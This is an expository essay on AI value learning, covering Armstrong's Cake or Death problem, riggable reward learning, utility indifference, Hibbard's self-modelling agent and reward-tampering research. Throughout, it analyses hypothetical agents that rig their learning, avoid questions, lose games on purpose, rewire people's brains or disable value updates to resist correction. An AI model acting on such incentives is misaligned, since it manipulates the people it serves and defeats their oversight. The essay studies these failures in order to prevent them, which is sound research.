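In Armstrong's main example, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives equal probability to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. Before acting, it can ask which is correct, and it will fully accept the answer. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because the expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for baking the cake.

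In the naive version of the problem, the agent judges its future actions by its present values. It expects to bake one cake if the answer is "cake" and to cause three deaths if the answer is "death". Its present values give only half weight to either result:

Asking: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

Not asking: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

So the agent doesn't ask. From its present point of view, learning that cake is correct would only make it waste an opportunity. If it judged each future by the values it would have learned by then, as in Dewey's formula, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask. Judging by present values is a mistake that Armstrong warns designers can easily make without realising it. Hibbard's acting agent, which also judges the future by a utility function fixed in the present, likewise decided not to ask Ana about turning the wood into a park.

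An agent's current utility function can conflict with the updates its design requires. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. He prefers this description to Armstrong's "motivated value selection" because it covers more cases. For example, an agent that maximises utility subject to constraints has a reason to remove them.

Judging the future by future values doesn't solve the sophisticated version, in which the agent has worked out from earlier observations that if it asks, the answer will be "cake". Asking would therefore commit it to baking one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values remain evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask and causes the deaths.

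This agent knows what it would hear, but its values depend on actually hearing it. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. If the agent could make three cakes or cause one death, the same flaw would make it eager to ask. Hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and staying uncertain only 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 units of utility to be told "cake". Armstrong notes that this sacrifice could include things very painful for people.

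### Conservation of expected ethics

Ordinary beliefs don't have this flaw if the believer follows the rules of probability. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has an infection. She orders a test and thinks a positive result is as likely as a negative one. If a positive result would raise her estimate to 60%, a negative one must lower it to zero, because the average has to remain 30%. She can expect the test to change her estimate, but not to raise or lower it on average. If she already knew that the test would be positive, her estimate would already be 60%.

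Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. Let C(u) be the statement that u is the correct utility function. Then for every u and every action a,

E[P(C(u)) | a] = P(C(u))

The left side is the probability the agent expects to give C(u) after taking action a, and the right side is the probability it gives C(u) now. Asking can still move the probability of the cake function from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but only if the agent thinks the two answers are equally likely. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already value only cake. It then places no value on causing three deaths, so it has no reason to avoid asking.

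Unlike the doctor's beliefs, which must obey the rule under probability theory, P(u | h) can violate it. Designers could specify that only a spoken answer counts as evidence, which would produce the sophisticated problem. Ryan Carey pointed out in a comment on one of Armstrong's later posts that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same rule, under the name Weak Desire Reflection.

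The simple form of the rule fails when a statement mixes facts with values. Suppose the agent can produce three of one thing but only one of the other, and it doesn't yet know whether cake or death is the easy option but will find out before it acts. If it learns nothing about values, it will choose the easy option, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But suppose a reliable source will tell it that "the moral value is the hard one". After hearing this, it would have to choose the hard option and would get only 1, so it avoids the source. If the source would instead say that the moral value is the easy one, the agent would expect to get 3 and would try hard to hear it.

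Hearing the statement doesn't violate the equation, because the agent has no idea which option is hard and so still gives cake and death a probability of 0.5 each. But the statement changes how the values depend on the facts. The agent now gives cake a probability of 0 if cake is easy and 1 if cake is hard.

Armstrong's repair is to require the rule to hold given any fact x:

E[P(C(u) | x, a)] = P(C(u) | x)

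An agent that knows what the source would say must now accept, before hearing it, that death is wrong if death is easy, so it will choose the hard option whether or not it listens. Armstrong argues that an agent that meets this condition and judges future actions by future values will never avoid free information about facts, values, or mixtures of the two. Such an agent also has no desire to learn about values for its own sake. Designers could add that desire, but the agent might then avoid people whose opinions would make it less certain.

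He admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. The same paper therefore turns to a different design, in which compensating rewards make an agent indifferent to changes in its values.

A year later, *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) gave examples of actions that the simple rule allows. Suppose human answers will decide between two utility functions that an agent considers equally likely. The agent could ask people casually or emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people to give one answer or the other at random, or one that works out what they were going to say and rewires them to say the opposite. Each plan leaves the expected probabilities at one half. The rule prevents the agent from favouring a particular answer, but it doesn't require the answer to reflect what people wanted.

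### The child who asks a parent

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) separate these two failures with precise definitions. They consider an agent that takes a fixed number of turns. A reward function gives a number to each complete history, as a utility function does. A learning process is any rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h. This definition is deliberately broad and includes some processes that most people wouldn't call learning.

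The paper's running example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will ask one parent, the mother or the father, and adopt whatever career that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker reward function, R_B, gives a reward of 10, and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives a reward of 1.

A learning process is unriggable if, at every point, the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does next. The expected reward function is an average weighted by probability, such as ½R_B + ½R_D. If the agent's choices can change this average, the process is riggable.

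A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on which environment the agent is in. Write μ for a possible environment, which here means a pair of answers that the parents would give if asked. There must then be fixed probabilities P(R | μ), unaffected by the agent's actions, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The agent infers from its history which environment it is probably in, and the environment determines the reward function. The agent therefore learns about values the same way it learns about any other fact.

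The child always follows the same procedure, but its classification depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes beforehand | Asking the mother | Asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Even chance of each | Even chance of each | Unriggable but influenceable |
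| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Even chance of each | Even chance of each | Uninfluenceable |

In the top row, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask, and so learns nothing. In the bottom row, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world, which the child can learn by asking either of them.

The middle row is harder to classify. The child can't favour banking, because each parent is equally likely to name it, but the career still depends partly on whom the child asks. In one environment, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If the process were uninfluenceable, this environment would have to determine the career. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking, which is possible only if every environment that fits this answer, including this one, leads to banking. A child who asks the father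 and hears "doctor" becomes certain of medicine, so the same environment would also have to lead to medicine. It can't lead to both, so the process is influenceable.

The process in the middle row is also unstable, because it becomes riggable if the child overhears both parents' opinions and they disagree. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* compares it with a version in which one hidden fact determines what either parent would answer. The probability of hearing each answer is the same in both versions, but the hidden-fact version remains uninfluenceable when the child gets extra information.

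### Processes that only look like learning

*Learning and manipulating learning*, an informal companion to the 2020 paper, gives a simpler example of rigging. Someone tosses a coin and leaves it on a rock, and an agent adopts one goal if its last look at the coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. The agent starts with a probability of one half for each goal and updates when it looks. Because the agent can also turn the coin over, it can choose which goal it adopts. Without that ability, this would seem like a reasonable way to learn.

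The same article describes an agent that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. A hasty agent would ask a random guard at once and treat the answer as correct, while a careful agent would first find out which guard is truthful and then ask that one. Only the hasty plan is a proper learning process, even though the careful one seems better. The careful agent has time to work out that the truthful guard will probably say "cake" and that death would be easier to provide. It can then leave before it has to ask, or force the guard to say "death". The hasty agent has no such opportunity. It learns what the guard it picked would say, which may have little to do with what people prefer but is a real fact about the world that the agent can't change.

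Rigging can also appear when designers add a useful ability. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gives forum users access to private pages if they know a password. If the bot can only ask users for the password and check their answers, it can't affect who knows it. But if it can send users any message, it can tell them the password, ask for it, and receive its reward for letting them in.

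### Losing at chess on purpose

Preventing an agent from favouring one reward function is not enough to stop harmful manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent will play white, and its reward will be 1 if white wins. If the coin lands tails, the agent will play black, and its reward will be 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to invert its reward without changing which side it plays.

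The process is unriggable because the agent is equally likely to want white or black to win, whether or not it inverts its reward. But if it inverts, it will always want its opponent to win, and losing at chess is much easier than winning. An agent that would win half its games against a good opponent could raise its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1 by inverting and then playing badly. It would do so every time, and its designers would get the opposite of what they wanted.

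This is the problem of the mixed statement again. The inversion leaves the overall probabilities the same but reverses their connection with a fact, in this case the side the agent plays. The repaired form of conservation of expected ethics would rule this out, because it does not let an action change the probability that the agent should want white to win if the coin lands heads. That probability is 1 without the inversion and 0 with it.

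### What the two theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that the doctor can't expect a test to move her estimate in a particular direction. The agent's future beliefs about the environment must average to its present beliefs, whatever it does. If the reward function depends only on the environment, the expected reward function must stay the same too.

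The first main theorem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process over a larger set of environments with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The agent's observations also have the same probabilities under both processes, so its best behaviour is the same. The theorem holds because there are usually more deterministic environments than histories, which leaves plenty of freedom to choose a reward function for each environment.

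The middle row of the table shows how this works. The four environments are already enough if the learner may use new mixtures of the two reward functions:

| What the parents would say | Reward function in that environment |
|---|---|
| Both banker | 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D |
| Both doctor | 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B |
| One of each | 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D |

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the expected reward function is the average of the top and bottom entries, which is R_B. The same calculation works for the other answers. Each environment now has one fixed reward function, so the process is uninfluenceable, and the child behaves as before. However, some of the functions are odd. For instance, when both parents favour banking, the child is penalised for succeeding as a doctor.

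The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because an uninfluenceable process is only as good as the set of environments used to define it. The theorem also applies to the chess game, where the larger set has to include environments in which the coin's outcome depends on whether the agent inverted its reward. No real coin behaves like this, and *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the set may need "impossible" environments. Once they are included, the process counts as uninfluenceable, but its best behaviour is the same as before, so the agent still inverts its reward and loses on purpose.

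The other theorem is about riggable processes and shows how much an agent might give up to rig one. Suppose that asking the mother now costs the child 1 point under either reward function. The mother will say banker, and the father will say doctor:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by R_B | 9 | 10 |
| Score by R_D | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher on both reward functions. But a child who asks the mother will be scored by R_B and get 9, while a child who asks the father will be scored by R_D and get 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because the chosen action is certain to score lower on every reward function the agent might learn.

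They prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a sacrifice. If one plan is certain to do better than another by every reward function, it also does better by any average of them. In an unriggable process that average doesn't depend on the plan, so the agent prefers the better plan. They also prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced, without changing the structure of the learning process, so that the agent sacrifices reward with certainty. A riggable process has two actions that lead to different expected reward functions. The proof chooses new functions that all score the first action 1 point below the second, but the function learned after the first action gives much higher scores to both. The agent therefore takes the first action, as the child asks the mother.

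The theorem doesn't show that every riggable agent behaves this badly, because the original reward functions may happen to be ones for which rigging is harmless or not worthwhile for the agent. But designers who didn't know in advance which reward functions the agent would consider couldn't rely on that.

### What would have been written in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues offer a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with the example of an envelope. Suppose people tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what was written, so the process is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself. They could instead tell it to maximise what would have been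 in the envelope an hour from now if they had never turned it on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

In general, the designers choose a default policy, which may be to do nothing. For each environment, they work out which histories this policy would produce and which reward functions the original learning process would derive from them:

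P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | default policy, μ) P(R | h)

The result depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does. In the example of the two guards, the agent could use the answer the truthful guard would have given if the agent had asked at once. It could then take as long as it liked to find out which guard is truthful, without being able to change that answer.

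Hibbard's acting agent relies on judgements from before it began to act, so it resembles the agent with the envelope from an hour ago. A counterfactual version could use the later judgements of people in a world without the agent. But those people might know much less about the choices the agent has created, and the agent could never observe them to check its predictions.

### The gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid of four squares by three. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting position, and a stethoscope lies one square south. The father is one square west, and the mother is two squares east. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent adopts the career named by the first parent it visits, and until then it gives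 each reward function half weight.

They compared this ordinary agent with a counterfactual one whose default policy is to walk east to the mother. For the counterfactual agent, the correct career is therefore the one the mother would name, whether or not it visits her. The researchers used this as the standard for judging both agents. They trained the agents by trial and error with a common algorithm called Q-learning, repeating each set-up 1,000 times. The table shows the values of the policies the agents learned:

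| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
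| Parents agree, either career equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and loses reward for one move. The ordinary agent makes five moves, walking to the mother and back, because only her spoken answer can make it fully value the money. This detour is worse by both reward functions, so it is an example of the sacrifice in the theorem.

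When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary trained agent avoids asking them, which is an example of the sophisticated Cake or Death problem. While it remains uncertain, it values the money at half of 10, which leaves 4.9 after the 0.1 penalty for the move. Asking would commit it to a stethoscope worth only 1. Under the correct reward function, it earns nothing from the money and loses 0.1 for the move.

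With all four pairs equally likely, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. It calculates its expected reward as 5.2, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. It does average 5.2 when the parents agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, it pursues the wrong career and ends with −0.3, so its actual average reward is 2.45.

That result depends on choosing to treat the mother's answer as correct. If the default policy had been to visit the father, the ordinary agent would have made no mistakes in this case. Its behaviour in the two upper rows is a stronger criticism, because it wasted moves or avoided the question even though both parents' answers were known in advance. The experiment was also very favourable to the counterfactual method, because the agent had exact probabilities for what each parent would say. An agent in the real world would have to infer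 what people would have told it in circumstances that never happened.

### What an uninfluenceable process leaves open

An agent that can't affect which reward function it learns may still manipulate people if that function gives it a reason to. Koen Holtman, in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, imagines a learning process that always produces the same reward function, which measures how much the agent's teacher smiles. The agent's actions can't change the result, so the process is unriggable and uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Hibbard found the same fault in his own 2001 proposal. His remedy, which fixes who judges the future, restricts both what the utility function contains and how the agent learns it.

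Holtman also worries about agents whose beliefs are wrong. The same procedure is riggable or uninfluenceable depending on what the child believes about the parents. Designers could therefore make a process formally uninfluenceable by giving the agent a prior in which nobody's answers depend on its actions, even though real people's answers would still depend on them. Holtman suspects that an agent with such strange assumptions might act unsafely or very inefficiently, but he tried to construct a clear example and couldn't.

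Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will "almost certainly be riggable" if humans can modify it while it runs. The agent can encourage or prevent such modifications, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must rigorously settle many questions before they switch the agent on, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Settling these questions is again the problem of finding people in a learned model. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and to change later.

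## Choosing which moment's human values the agent serves

Hibbard's acting agent uses an evaluator history h_x that is fixed before the agent starts to act, so it keeps serving the values people held then, however many years pass. The designers could instead move h_x forward from time to time, or place it in the future that the agent is judging, so that the people living in each future would rate it.

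These settings can lead to very different choices. Suppose an agent can cure a common disease, alter people's brains so that everything pleases them, or teach people to enjoy things that bore them now. The table shows how people would rate each result today and how they would rate it afterwards.

| Plan | Rating by people now | Rating by the same people afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cure | 0.7 | 0.7 |
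| Alter | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Teach | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The agent picks the cure if h_x stays in the present and alters people's brains if h_x is in the future being judged, as in the earlier choice between a medical programme and brain surgery.

When h_x moves forward, the result depends on whether the agent's utility function takes the moves into account. Suppose people rate each step by the values they held one step earlier, each plan has its full effect within one step, and γ is 0.99. A rating of r at every step then adds up to r/(1 − 0.99), or 100r. An agent whose utility function includes the moves calculates:

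Cure: 100 × 0.7 = 70

Teach: 0.6 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.7

Alter: 0.1 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.1

An agent that scores each step by the values people hold at that step alters people's brains, because people object for only one step. An agent that scores the whole future by present values gets 70 for curing the disease, 60 for teaching and 10 for altering brains, so it cures the disease, even if its designers plan to replace its utility function later.

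### Hibbard's dilemma

Hibbard doesn't want to leave h_x in the present forever. He expects people to become richer, better educated and more intelligent, and he thinks they would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems still ran the world according to their old values. Few people today would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. Letting the utility function change is risky, but he thinks it is riskier to let it diverge badly from people's values.

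Current alignment methods have a similar weakness. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that some methods permanently target one set of values, while personalised assistants target the preferences they currently infer for a user. Neither approach allows for later changes in the user or society.

Later values are not always better, however. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI should follow people's latest answers, their earlier ones or some combination when their answers to moral questions change over time. Later answers may come from better-formed preferences, but they may also come from people who have stopped weighing all the information in front of them, in which case the earlier answers would be a better guide.

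Building regular updates into the agent's definition would keep its values from going stale, but its current utility function may give it a reason to prevent those updates. Suppose that people are coming to appreciate teaching without any help from the agent, and that in ten steps they will rate it 0.9 and the cure still 0.7. An update due at that point will switch the agent from curing to teaching. By its current function, ten steps of curing followed by endless teaching are worth about 61. If it instead spent those ten steps disabling the update, earning nothing, and then cured people for ever, the total would be about 63. An agent that foresees the switch would therefore disable the update, even though the change in people's values is harmless.

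*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a dilemma in choosing which moment's values the agent serves. If the agent learns how values change from one action to the next, it has an incentive to modify people. If it instead judges all its options by the values of a single moment, and its definition regularly updates to a later moment, it may act to remove those updates from its definition.

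### Why an ideal agent keeps its utility function

Hibbard proved that an idealised agent will not choose to change its utility function. This property is otherwise reassuring, but it gives the agent a motive to block updates. He first published the proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where he noted that the result agrees with earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Steve Omohundro. Schmidhuber had designed a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. Omohundro had argued that AI systems in general will try to protect their goals.

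In the proof, each decision has two parts, an action a′ and a policy π′ that will make the next decision. The agent can keep its policy or replace it, and a replacement might pursue a completely different goal. But the agent scores every option with its present utility function u:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = (a′, π′)

As before, the value after an action is an average over the observations that might follow. Let π* be the policy that always picks the pair with the highest value, and that replaces itself only for a strict improvement. The proof then goes as follows:

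1. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy π′ is strictly better than any option that keeps π*.
2. Then switching must also be better than keeping π* and taking the same action. Since the same observations can follow with the same probabilities, there must be at least one observation after which π′ is worth more than π*.
3. The history up to that observation is the same in both cases, so u gives it the same score. The difference must come from what the two policies choose next.
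4. But π* chooses the pair with the highest value at that point, so π′ cannot do better. This contradicts the supposition.

The proof assumes that the agent has enough resources to do the calculation exactly and that the environment affects it only through its observations. The proof also depends on the rule about strict improvements, since without it the agent might switch between equally good policies.

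Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a stronger result. They compared three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | What it assumes about its later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either its current policy or its later one will choose them | It gives itself a function that always returns 1 |
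| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current policy will choose them | It is indifferent to changing itself and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its current one | The policy it will really have by then will choose them | It makes only changes that are harmless by its current function |

One example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. A hedonistic agent types the command, but a realistic agent does not, because it foresees that it would then stop trying to win.

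Hibbard proves only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, however the agent breaks ties. They acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports the state of the board.

If h_x is taken from the future being judged, the agent changes the people who will score that future, just as a hedonistic agent changes itself.

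Neither proof covers an update that designers build into the agent, because both are about changes that the agent chooses in order to increase its current utility. Hibbard says this about his own proof. His acting agent would redefine its utility function at set times, whether or not the current function favoured the change. If the agent also had an action that removed the updates, the reasoning in the proofs would favour taking it. Everitt and colleagues draw the same conclusion about value learning. If a realistic agent learns by replacing its initial utility function, it will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, and it will resist designers who discover that the initial function was wrong.

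### An agent that learns from its own record

Hibbard's 2015 answer is a "self-modelling" agent, which he designed partly so that it could estimate from experience how much additional computing power is worth. An agent with limited computing power can't work this out with the usual forward-looking equations, because it can't calculate what it would do with more. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength depends on search depth in a regular way, so researchers can predict how well an improved program will play before they build it.

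The self-modelling agent looks back at each action it has taken and calculates the value of what followed. For the action at step i, as seen from the present step t, this value is

pv(i, k) = Σⱼ γ^(j−i) u_human_values(h_(i−1), h_k, h_j) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

where j runs from i to t. The model comes from the history just before the action, people at step k do the rating, and the division makes short and long records comparable. The agent then finds the most probable program that explains its record of actions and values, and uses it to predict the value of each possible next action.

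Hibbard sets k to i − 1, so the people alive just before an action judge it. The judges change from one entry in the record to the next, and the program has to learn the whole procedure, including how they change. In his view this removes the conflict over updates, because the agent's definition no longer contains a separate step that its learned values would count against.

He says that this choice of k still gives the agent an incentive to modify people. That is clearly true for a forward-looking agent, as the total of 99.1 for altering brains shows. The incentive is harder to find in the self-modelling equations, which pick the action with the highest predicted value according to people from before that action. Under an exact calculation, altering brains would still score only 0.1. The danger probably comes from the learning, because people would rate almost everything near 1 after an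 alteration, and an approximate model might count those ratings toward the value of the alteration.

### The filter and its three conditions

Hibbard's remedy is to give a value of 0 to any past action after which people rate the same history higher. The test compares the ratings of people at a later step n with those of people just before the action:

δ(n) = pv(i, n) − pv(i, i − 1)

Both terms use the same events, weights and environment model, so only the judges differ. In the running example, δ is 0 for curing, 0.3 for teaching and 0.9 for altering. (These figures leave out a constant factor of 1/(1 − γ), which doesn't affect the test.)

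Designers must choose one of three conditions for an action to keep its value:

- Condition 1: δ(n) ≤ 0 at every later step n.
- Condition 2: Σₙ δ(n) ≤ 0, so that the average change is not positive.
- Condition 3: Σₙ (n − i + 1) δ(n) ≤ 0, so that later changes count for more.

The next table applies them to records of three steps. The last two rows add a craze that soon turns to boredom and a taste that people acquire slowly.

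| Action | δ after one, two and three steps | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 0, 0, 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Teach | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Alter | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Start a craze | 0.3, −0.2, −0.2 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Introduce an acquired taste | −0.3, 0, 0.2 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Hibbard describes Condition 3 as requiring a regression line through the values of δ to have a negative slope. This is correct only if the line is forced through the origin, because its slope then has the same sign as the sum in the condition. An ordinary regression line can have a slope of the opposite sign. If δ is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 over three steps, the ordinary line falls by 0.3 per step, but the sum is 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3, so the action fails the condition. Forcing the line through the origin makes sense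 because the origin represents the moment just before the action, when δ is 0 by definition.

All three conditions reject teaching as well as altering, because the filter measures only whether people become easier to please. A person who learns to read music will probably enjoy the same concerts more, and so will a person whose brain an AI has rewired. In the running example, the filter does no harm because present-day people prefer the cure anyway. But if they rated teaching 0.75, it would be the best plan by their own standards, and the filter would still give it 0.

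The test also compares people before and after an action, rather than with and without it. If the agent cures a disease, and a year later a charity opens schools that make people more appreciative, their ratings of the same history rise. The cure then fails Condition 1 even though it didn't cause the rise. Over a long record, ratings will almost always rise slightly at some later step, and a single rise is enough to fail Condition 1. However, an action that lowers ratings by leaving people bitter and harder to please passes all three conditions.

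Hibbard also writes the filter into a utility function for an idealised forward-looking agent. The function scores a history by how people from one step earlier rate it if every past action satisfies the chosen condition, and scores it 0 otherwise. The goal-preservation proof applies to this agent because the function never changes. But under Condition 2, an agent that once taught people something would score 0 until negative values of δ cancelled the positive ones. This would give it a new incentive to make people dislike what they had learned to enjoy.

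### What Hibbard could not prove

The filter gives values only to past actions. Whether the agent avoids similar actions in the future depends on how well its learned program generalises. Hibbard admits that it is hard to imagine proving that the program will prevent future actions that corrupt human values. He suggests estimating the probability of failure instead.

Hibbard's proof about goal preservation doesn't help here, since the self-modelling agent breaks four of its assumptions. The agent only approximates the best action, it doesn't evaluate actions by looking forward step by step, its surroundings can damage or reprogram it, and it sometimes acts at random so that rivals can't predict it. Hibbard would exclude any action that directly rewrites the agent's program. But the agent could build another machine to do the rewriting, and he doubts that a simple filter could recognise every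 plan of that kind, so he relies on removing the agent's motive for such plans.

Hibbard would delay the agent's start until the estimated errors in its model fell below a set limit. This standard is sensible for errors that show up in ordinary data, but it would be much less informative about the worst kinds of manipulation, because no responsible designer would let an agent alter people's brains to give it examples of what to avoid.

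### Paying the agent for the change

Armstrong removes the motive to resist an update by compensating the agent for it. He first used this idea, called utility indifference, for an off switch, and then extended it to changes in values. Suppose the agent has the utility function u and receives a signal to adopt v. Its new utility function is

v − E(v | the update happens) + E(u | the update is blocked)

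plus a constant left over from earlier updates. The middle term takes away everything the agent expects to gain under its new values, and the last term gives it what it would have expected under its old ones.

In the example of the update that the agent would rather disable, suppose the update is now due. The agent expects 70 under its old function if it goes on curing people, and 90 under the new one if it switches to teaching. Updating gives it 90 − 90 + 70 = 70, the same as keeping its old values. Spending time on disabling the update would lower this total.

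The agent also has no reason to make its future values easy to satisfy. If it altered people's brains so that the new function could yield 100, the formula would subtract 100 instead of 90. Armstrong proves that such an agent is indifferent between any two utility functions it might receive, as long as steering towards one of them neither helps nor harms its present goals.

He gives "the update is blocked" a meaning by sending the signal through a random device that almost always lets it pass but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Before the update, the agent behaves as though the signal will always be blocked. It doesn't actually believe this, so nobody has to deceive it.

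This indifference has several drawbacks. The agent has no motive to protect the equipment that delivers its updates, so it may dismantle that equipment for parts or build other agents without it. It will also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain under its present values. An agent that will soon care about teaching might pull down every school today if the bricks could improve one clinic. Armstrong says that indifference requires this behaviour, though he accepts that it may be undesirable. He also wants the agent to resist changes that its designers did not authorise, so the designers have to specify in advance what counts as a proper signal.

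### Agents that consider or ignore later changes

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse such motives with causal influence diagrams, which represent an agent's decisions, its rewards and the relevant parts of the world as points, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a motive to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a chain shows only that the motive is possible.

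An ordinary reinforcement learner's actions can affect its later reward function and, through it, its later rewards. Designers can cut this causal path by having the agent score all future states with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and credit the idea to Schmidhuber. It resembles fixing h_x at the present while the agent plans, then moving it forward for the next decision.

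An agent's later reward function will determine its later actions, which affect the future it is evaluating with its current function. An agent that takes this into account has a motive to keep its reward function unchanged. If it instead plans as though it will always follow its current function, it neither resists changes nor seeks them.

A small grid world illustrates the difference. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also change the rewards by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner switches on the rewards for both objects and collects everything. An agent that considers later changes to its reward function keeps away from the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores those changes doesn't avoid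 the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

The agent that considers changes corresponds to the 2016 paper's realistic agent, and the agent that ignores them corresponds to its ignorant agent. The 2016 paper treated ignorance as a defect because the agent might damage itself without caring, whereas the later paper treats it as a possible advantage because people can correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it. Ignoring later changes seems better for an agent meant to keep up with changing human values. People, rather than the agent, would then guard the update system.

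Hibbard's original acting agent ignores later changes if it follows its equations exactly, because in those equations it chooses every later action by its present u. In the earlier example, it would expect to keep curing people after the update and would value that future at 70, so it would not prefer a plan worth 63. The conflict that worries Hibbard arises once the agent predicts how it will actually behave, as a more capable agent might.

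An agent that ignores changes to its reward function plans badly. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then remove them when its reward function changes. The counterfactual value learning described earlier lets an agent prepare for several possible reward functions at once, but the agent may disregard a real correction that people would not have made in the imagined world.

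The same problem arises when an agent improves its model of the world. Hibbard proposed basing rewards on the agent's beliefs, but Everitt and colleagues point out that two models can represent the same belief differently. One might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one model would produce the opposite preferences under the other. An agent that considered this would have a reason to keep its old model and stop learning. Hibbard's human-values procedure is less exposed to this problem because it reads people's answers through channels with a fixed meaning. But a better model can still change what the modelled people say, so an agent that looks ahead could object to updating h_m as well as h_x.

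### Leaving people's values out of the plan

These guarantees also assume that the reward function is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can see it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Human values are not private in this sense, because people act on them. Suppose half the patients distrust a new treatment. An agent that judges the future by present-day values can still gain by making patients more trusting, because more of them will then accept the treatment, even though it can't gain just by making people easier to please.

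*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related objection to alignment that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences. By that measure, a system that respects people's choices looks the same as one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

Path-specific objectives address this by removing an agent's motive to use people's values as a means to any end. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. One of their examples is people's political beliefs. To score an action, the agent calculates the reward that would follow if the action had its usual effects on everything else but the delicate part developed as it would have after some default action. The agent therefore gets no credit for benefits that come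 through changing the delicate part.

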